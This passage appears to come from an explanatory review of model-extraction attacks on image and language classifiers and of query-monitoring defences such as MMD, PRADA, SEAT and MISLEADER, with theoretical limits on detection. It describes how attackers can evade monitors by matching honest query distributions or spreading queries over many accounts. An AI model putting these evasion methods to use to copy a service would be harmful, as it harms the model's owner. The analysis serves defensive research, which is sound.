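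MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within the honest set) − 2 · (average similarity between them)

If all three averages are 0.5, the result is 0 and the window looks honest. If the window's queries have an average similarity of 0.6 to one another and only 0.4 to honest queries, while the honest queries' average similarity to one another stays at 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.3. The threshold comes from comparing honest queries with other honest queries.

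Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairs of attack and honest traffic. The attack queries included medical questions, prompts built from templates and text based on Wikipedia, while most of the honest queries came from the victim's task. They also adapted PRADA and SEAT to text and ran them on the same windows. The table shows how often each detector raised an alarm for different shares of attack queries in the window.

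| Detector | Honest only | 5% attack | 10% attack | All attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

The adapted versions performed much better than the originals. With its original scoring, PRADA raised alarms on 51.6% of honest streams and 49.0% of attack streams. SEAT raised them on 14.3% and 15.0%, so neither could distinguish attacks from honest use. Part of the improvement came from raising an alarm when a score was unusual in either direction. This fits the image experiments in which an attacker's distances sometimes looked more normal than an honest customer's.

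Detection improved with window size as much as the pooling calculation suggests. In a test on five of the pairs, with 10% attack traffic, MMD caught 4.8% of 100-query windows and 93.6% of 1,500-query windows. The detector also depends on a clean record of honest traffic. When 5% of the supposedly honest reference queries came from attackers, it flagged 62.7% of honest windows.

These results are encouraging, but the attack queries mostly differed from the honest ones in topic or style, as ImageNet photographs differ from retinal scans. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later retested MMD, PRADA and SEAT on attacks that choose their queries in different ways. MMD and SEAT detected an attack that generates its queries from templates and follow-up questions. The queries of another attack, drawn from a fixed pool of public chat logs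 and question sets, were largely indistinguishable from honest traffic.

After 1,000 queries, the clone trained on natural prompts averaged 61.1% on six standard tests, compared with 59.1% for the clone trained on generated queries. The detectors responded to how the attacker had produced the queries, which made little difference to how much the clone learned.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) used logs of real chats to study attacks spread over many accounts. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with jointly unusual queries caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none. But if the attacker's queries follow the same distribution as those of some honest customers, no monitor that sees only the queries can tell them apart, so catching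 the attacker means flagging those customers as well.

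## When diverse public data makes detection fail

Detectors identify an attacker's queries by how they differ from those of honest customers. The more similar the two groups' images are, the fewer attack queries even a perfect detector can catch.

### The most a per-query detector can catch

Let P be the distribution of honest queries and Q the distribution of attack queries. Whatever method a per-query detector uses, it divides all possible images into a set A that it flags and a remainder that it accepts. Its true positive rate (TPR) is Q(A), the probability that an attack query falls in A, and its false positive rate (FPR) is P(A). The total variation distance d between P and Q is the largest difference that any set of images can produce:

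d = max |Q(A) − P(A)|, over all sets A

The detector's own set can't do better than the best possible set, so

TPR − FPR ≤ d

The distance d is 0 when the two groups send exactly the same mix of images and 1 when they have no images in common. If d is 0.1 and the owner accepts a false positive rate of 5%, no per-query detector can catch more than 15% of the attack queries. A detector that flags some images at random obeys the same bound, because it is an average of detectors that each flag a fixed set of images. If attackers also send 1% of the queries, at most about 3% of the alarms will be correct.

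The detector may not reach this limit. Suppose 60% of honest queries show animals, 30% vehicles and 10% furniture, while the attacker sends 50% animals, 30% vehicles and 20% furniture, and the images differ in no other way. The distance is 0.1, and the best detector flags all the furniture, which catches 20% of the attack queries and 10% of the honest ones. To keep false positives at 5%, it can flag only half of the furniture, so it catches 10% of the attack queries, below the limit of 15%.

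The bound can also be used in reverse, to calculate a minimum distance from the rates of any real detector. The table does this for detectors that Atli et al. and Xie et al. tested, with the victim's own test images as the honest queries.

| Honest images | Attack images | Detector | TPR | FPR | Distance is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic5 | ImageNet | Filter | 99% | 1% | 0.98 |
| MNIST | EMNIST digits | SAME | 95% | 1.3% | 0.94 |
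| CUBS200 | ImageNet | Filter | 93% | 7% | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SAME | 95% | 44% | 0.51 |
| Caltech256 | ImageNet | ODIN | 88% | 44% | 0.44 |

The true distances may be much larger. The pretrained network in Gurve and colleagues' test distinguished CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 98.0%, which is possible only if the distance between them is at least 0.8.

The MNIST result shows that images of the same subject can be out-of-distribution, since both sets are handwritten digits. An attacker who collects public images of the victim's classes may still send queries that differ from the owner's images in how they were taken, cropped or processed.

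A detector with a poor score can fail even when the distance is large. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, sent random noise to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which gave 59% of the noise images a confidence above 90%. Noise looks nothing like a photograph, so a better score could easily separate the two. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 reduced that share to 0.00001%, but with the threshold at 90%, it also raised the false positive rate on real test images from 4.7% to 15.9%.

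If a detector misses most attack queries, either the distance is large and a better detector will help, or the distance is close to zero and no detector will. Measured rates can prove that the distance is large, but not that it is small, because someone might still build a better detector.

### How the limit changes over many queries

An account-level detector compares whole series of queries. If each query is an independent draw from P or Q, the distance between two series of n queries satisfies

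dₙ ≤ 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

With d = 0.1, the limit rises from 0.1 for one query to 0.65 for ten. A detector with a 5% false positive rate could therefore catch at most 70% of attacking accounts after ten queries. With d = 0.001, the limit is only 0.095 after 100 queries, so a detector with the same false positive rate could catch at most 14.5% of them.

These figures say what is impossible. To see what is achievable, suppose the owner knows the set A that best separates the two groups, counts how many of an account's queries fall in it, and sets the threshold halfway between the two expected counts. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random quantities, then limits each of the two error rates to

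error ≤ exp(−n · d² / 2)

About 920 queries are enough for both errors to fall below 1% when d is 0.1. When d is 0.01, the guarantee requires about 92,000 queries, more than the 60,000 in the original Knockoff Nets experiments. A distance ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many queries, so splitting the attack among many accounts becomes more effective as the attacker's images get closer to the customers'.

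If d is exactly 0, dₙ is 0 for every n, so examining more independent queries doesn't help the owner detect the attack. The owner can still notice how many queries an account sends, since few bird-watchers upload 60,000 photographs. But some legitimate customers also send many queries, so a high count alone doesn't show that an account is copying the classifier.

Real customers also differ from one another, which sets a second limit. Suppose a share s of honest accounts send queries just like the attacker's. A detector must then flag those accounts as often as it flags attackers, so

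FPR ≥ s · TPR

If s is 2%, catching 90% of attackers means flagging at least 1.8% of honest accounts, however many queries the owner collects. In a service with 100 attackers among 100,000 accounts, the owner would catch 90 attackers and wrongly flag about 1,800 honest accounts. Khilar reached the same conclusion in general form in a study of language-model traffic.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda et al.) also derives upper limits on detection rates for defences that keep query histories. The attackers in that paper search for adversarial examples instead of copying the model, but the defences face the same trade-off between detections and false alarms.

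### Conditions that bring attack and honest queries closer

Of the conditions that make detection fail, a broad victim task has the best experimental support. When the victim recognises everyday objects, as the Caltech256 victim does, many ImageNet photographs could have come from a customer. Atli and colleagues conclude that their filter suits specific tasks such as traffic signs better than general classifiers with thousands of classes. None of their victims had more than 256 classes, so the claim about thousands of classes is an extrapolation, but a plausible one. Customers of a service that labels any photograph with one of 10,000 names send almost anything, so few natural images are out of distribution.

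The victim's training data can also be public and varied. Most detectors use the training images as a stand-in for honest queries. If the owner collected them from the same websites as the public image sets, the detector learns to treat the attacker's pool as familiar. Methods such as outlier exposure also require the owner to find images that are clearly outside the task, and a broad training set leaves fewer of them. The closed-world experiments by Orekondy and colleagues are an extreme case, because the adaptive attacker first used up the victim's own training images, which no detector of unfamiliar images should flag. Those experiments measured only the clone's accuracy and didn't include a detector.

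Attackers who know what the victim does can look for matching images. Knockoff Nets assumes that they don't know, but many services advertise their purpose. The researchers who copied the commercial face-analysis API sent it faces because they knew what it was for. How closely the images match the victim's usual traffic depends on the subject. Photographs of dogs from many owners and cameras probably resemble a dog-breed service's traffic quite well, while the digits in the table show how much two narrow collections can differ.

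Shafran and colleagues tested how well a confidence threshold detects queries that resemble a text classifier's training data. The victim was a language model trained on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, to predict whether one sentence follows from another. Sentences from Wikipedia, and even meaningless strings of real words, share much of their vocabulary with MNLI. The victim classified all of these with high confidence, so the threshold could hardly separate them from honest queries. The threshold worked better on strings of random letters. The result shows how a detector can fail when public data resembles the victim's, though it isn't evidence about images, which have no small shared vocabulary.

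The last condition depends only on the customers, whose queries (the distribution P) may be more varied than the training data. People upload screenshots, drawings, blurred pictures and photographs of the wrong thing. An owner who doesn't want to turn these customers away has to accept such images from attackers too. *D-ADD* gives the best evidence that a detector can tolerate some variety, since its detector still worked when honest customers sent images from a different source than the victim's training set. But these customers' images still belonged to the victim's classes, unlike the attackers'.

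### The argument from in-distribution data

Atli and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker can learn what the API is for and, in any domain, collect a large set of unlabelled images that hardly differ from the victim's training data. The attacker's queries then look like a normal customer's, and every method that tries to identify out-of-distribution inputs fails, including the one Atli and colleagues propose.

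Measurements support part of this argument. Their filter did worse the more the attacker's images had in common with the victim's, though CIFAR-10 was a partial exception. Orekondy and colleagues had also shown that clones learn very well from the victims' own training images.

Atli and colleagues didn't test a detector against an attacker with in-distribution images, but they reason that its true negative rate would drop to 50%. The total variation bound supports their point that detection would fail, but not the 50% figure. At a distance of 0, the detector can't distinguish attack queries from honest ones, so its true and false positive rates must be equal. The owner can still choose their level. A threshold that flags 5% of honest queries would also flag 5% of attack queries, leaving the true negative rate at 95%.

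The claim that attackers can find such data in any domain is also untested. Atli and colleagues name possible sources but don't measure how closely the images from these sources match any victim's. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the bound falls to zero only if the match is nearly perfect. An attacker's data would probably fall somewhere between ImageNet and the victim's own data, but nobody has measured where for a commercial service.

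Later work often treats the argument as settled. *ADS-C* (2026), which proposes altering a classifier's probabilities, calls out-of-distribution assumptions futile against attackers who have in-distribution data. It cites earlier work for this and adds no detection experiment. Other researchers still assume that attackers send out-of-distribution queries. Wen and colleagues, whose defence protects graph classifiers, define preventing copying as giving uninformative outputs to such queries. A defence could fully meet that definition and still do nothing against an attacker who has in-distribution graphs.

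Atli and colleagues conclude that a service can't prevent copying as long as it sells large numbers of cheap queries. Charging in advance for more than 100,000 queries would make it expensive to open many accounts, but would also exclude customers who can't afford the fee. They think rate limits and identity checks would inconvenience honest users and only slow an attack down. They recommend more research on watermarking, which helps the owner prove copying afterwards but doesn't stop it. One such method, DAWN, occasionally returns a false prediction, so that a clone trained on the service's answers repeats those errors. The owner can check for them only if the attacker makes the clone available for queries.

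### Cryptographic limits on monitoring queries

The total variation bound applies to every detector, even one with unlimited computing power. A real monitor has to finish in a reasonable time, so it may miss a difference that exists. Cryptography relies on such differences being hard to find. The total variation distance between a good encryption scheme's output and random data can be close to 1, but no known efficient test can tell the two apart.

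*Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) applied the idea to learning from queries. In its main example, a biologist has to run experiments in a laboratory where everyone can watch, and wants to learn how a molecule's structure affects its activity without revealing the findings or the hypothesis behind the experiments. A covert learning algorithm chooses queries that are informative to the learner, but an efficient observer who records every query and answer learns nothing more than they would from random examples.

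Canetti and Karchmer proved that such algorithms exist for certain mathematical functions, including decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple questions. The proofs assume that no efficient method can solve a problem called Learning Parity with Noise, as cryptographers widely believe. Each example in this problem is a string of bits, labelled odd or even according to the sum of the bits at certain secret positions. The task is to find those positions when some of the labels are wrong. Canetti and Karchmer point out that a service monitoring its queries is in the observer's position, which raises doubts about defences that depend on monitoring.

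*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) supports these doubts with a theorem about observational defences, which try to detect copying by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. The paper calls such a defence complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and stops them from copying the model. It proves that, if a strong version of the same hardness assumption holds, no efficient observational defence can be sound and also meet a basic form of completeness for models that a decision tree of moderate size can represent.

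These theorems concern functions of bit strings, where random strings can be normal input. Random pixels would look very strange on an image service, so the theorems don't show that an attacker can hide an attack on an image classifier. They do rule out a proof that monitoring works for every kind of model. An owner who wants such a guarantee for an image classifier has to rely on some property of images or customers that the theorems don't cover.

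Learning theory also limits how well occasional false answers can protect a classifier. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats any defence as replacing the true answer with a false one with some probability. For binary classifiers, the paper describes an extraction strategy that overcomes this randomness with only a logarithmic increase in the number of queries. An owner who can't tell attackers from customers has to keep false answers rare for everyone, so they do little to stop a clone from learning.

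What remains is to limit the number of answers. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models openly while their owners keep control, proves that no scheme of its kind is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited answers. It also derives a cap on the number of answers N that an owner can allow:

N < c · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

In this formula, d measures the complexity of the model (not the distance between queries), ε is the tolerance for the copy's accuracy, δ is a probability of failure and c is a constant. Halving ε quadruples the cap, because a more exact copy requires more examples. The formula is hard to apply to image classifiers because an attacker who starts from a pretrained network needs far fewer examples than one who trains from scratch. Raj and Varma's clones came close to their CIFAR-10 victims after 5,000 hard-label queries. A cap that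 low would also stop many legitimate customers.

### What an attacker with matching images still gains

An attacker who already has thousands of images from the victim's task has done much of the work of building a classifier. Shafran and colleagues argue that such an attacker gains little from the victim except labels, and that researchers therefore often exaggerate the threat of model stealing.

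They tested this on a CIFAR-10 victim with 95.54% accuracy. The attacker queried it only with a random share of its own training images. With 10% of the images, the clone reached 79.21% accuracy, and with 50% it reached 92.09%, or 0.96 times the victim's accuracy. They then trained clones on the same images with the victim's probabilities, with only its top classes, and with the true labels. All three kinds of clone were almost equally accurate, and with 30% of the images they also learned at about the same speed. An attacker who had the true labels would therefore have had no reason to query the victim.

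Surrogate images helped mainly when the attacker had few of the victim's training images. Shafran and colleagues fixed the total number of queries at the size of the victim's training set and used surrogate images for whatever the attacker lacked. This improved performance by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training images, but by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half of them. Experiments on indoor scenes, birds and Caltech256, with ImageNet as the surrogate dataset, followed the same pattern.

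Soft labels also helped much more when the attacker had little data. When the attacker combined 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images with random noise, the clone reached 26.4% with hard labels and 47.2% with soft ones. With 10% of the training images, it reached 81.3% and 82.6%. This qualifies the earlier finding that probabilities make clones much better, since they help much less when the attacker has good images than when the queries are unlike the task.

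Another experiment tested how much attackers rely on informative answers to unfamiliar queries. Shafran and colleagues explain the idea with a classifier whose two classes are separated by a straight line through a known point. An attacker who assumes the same line applies everywhere can find it by querying any part of the input space, including parts no customer uses. If the owner bends the boundary in those parts, the answers there reveal nothing about the boundary in the part customers use, and the attacker doesn't know which part that is.

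Shafran and colleagues applied this to real classifiers by giving plausible but false answers to every low-confidence query, much as Adaptive Misinformation does. The surrogate queries then lost most of their value, and some clones did worse than if the attacker had sent only the real images. They used this as a measuring tool and don't propose it as a defence, though they think someone could build an efficient one on the same principles. Strict thresholds also make the victim much less accurate for honest customers. With a temperature of 2, a threshold of 75% reduced the CIFAR-10 victim's accuracy from 95.5% to 91.4%, and a threshold of 95% reduced it to 60.4%.

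To get around false answers, an attacker would need to know which images are in-distribution. Shafran and colleagues argue that this leaves attackers few good options. Those who can recognise such images and have labels for them can already build a classifier, while those without labels can use the victim to label them. Anyone else must first collect enough real data to learn the difference. On this view, detection can be useful without stopping every attacker, because it forces those who remain to obtain real data.

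### How much cheap labels are worth

How much an attacker gains by getting labels from the victim model depends on what those labels would otherwise cost. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost about $2,000 through Google's labelling service or $2,400 through Amazon's, which charges 4 cents per image. At Amazon's price, an attack with 20 million generated queries saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012, while an attacker with 3,000 real images breaks even at 80 cents per query.

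The prices that Orekondy and colleagues reported for image-recognition services in 2018 were far below that second figure, at $0.001 to $0.002 per query. At those prices, labels from the victim model would be 20 to 40 times cheaper than labels from Amazon's human labellers. The prices are from different years, and a specialised service may charge more, but the comparison weakens the claim that attackers pay about as much as the owner. For CIFAR-10 the saving is about $2,300, which hardly justifies an elaborate defence. For a task with millions of images or expert labels, the saving could be most of the project's cost.

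Shafran and colleagues name medical imaging as an exception. They expect medical data to cost more to collect and label, though they ran no experiment on it. Expensive labels increase the owner's risk by making the victim model's answers more valuable to an attacker, but scarce images reduce it by making it harder to send queries that look like a clinic's.

Even retinal scans may not be scarce. Those in Atli and colleagues' experiments come from a public competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, so an attacker could download tens of thousands of them. But anyone who downloads the training scans also gets the clinicians' grades, and so has less reason to copy a classifier that does the same job. The owner is most at risk when unlabelled images are easy to find but labels are hard to get. Photographs of birds, plants or skin marks may fit that description better than retinal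 scans. For rare diseases or scans from new equipment, there may be no large public collection, and an attacker is more likely to use unrelated images that a detector can catch.

### MISLEADER, a defence without the out-of-distribution assumption

Cheng and colleagues designed MISLEADER so that it doesn't have to decide whether a query is familiar. The owner replaces the victim with a new model that gives honest customers nearly the same answers but is harder to learn from. In outline, training minimises

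(mismatch with the original model on honest images) − λ · (mismatch left after the best clone has trained)

The first term keeps the service useful. The second lowers the score when even a well-trained clone fails to match the defended model, and λ sets how much this matters. Suppose one candidate model has a mismatch of 0.02 with the original and leaves the best clone with a mismatch of 0.10, while for another candidate these mismatches are 0.05 and 0.60. With λ = 0.1, their scores are 0.01 and −0.01, so the owner prefers the second model, which has the lower score. With λ = 0.01, the scores are about 0.02 and 0.04, so the owner prefers the first.

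This is a bilevel optimisation problem, because one training process contains another. To score a candidate, the owner must know how well the best clone of it would perform, and that clone depends on the candidate's answers. Training a new clone after every small change would take far too long, so Cheng and colleagues use an approximation and derive limits on its error. In place of the attacker's queries, they use altered versions of the owner's images (data augmentation), so they don't need a separate set of outliers.

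The defended service is an ensemble of models with different architectures, each distilled from the original, intended to make the defence work against more kinds of clone. Kariyappa and colleagues also use a diverse ensemble, but their models are trained to give different predictions on out-of-distribution inputs, so the protection depends on the attacker's queries being of that kind.

In a test with generated queries, MISLEADER reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 clone from 87.4% to 40.7%, which is still about four times the accuracy of guessing. Model-Guardian did better against a similar attack, but mainly by ending the customer's access, while MISLEADER keeps answering queries. This comparison is rough. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* points out that results from different papers are hard to compare because researchers have no standard way of designing and evaluating these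 attacks.

Generated images are very different from ordinary photographs, so this result doesn't show how well MISLEADER would work against Knockoff Nets or an attacker with matching images. An attacker with matching images is especially hard to defend against, because if the service correctly classifies 93% of honest customers' images, 93% of the labels the attacker gets will also be correct. The owner can make the probabilities less informative, but Shafran and colleagues found that top classes alone were almost as useful as full probabilities to an attacker with real data. They conclude that no defence can stop an attacker who samples only in-distribution images without also making the model worse for honest customers.
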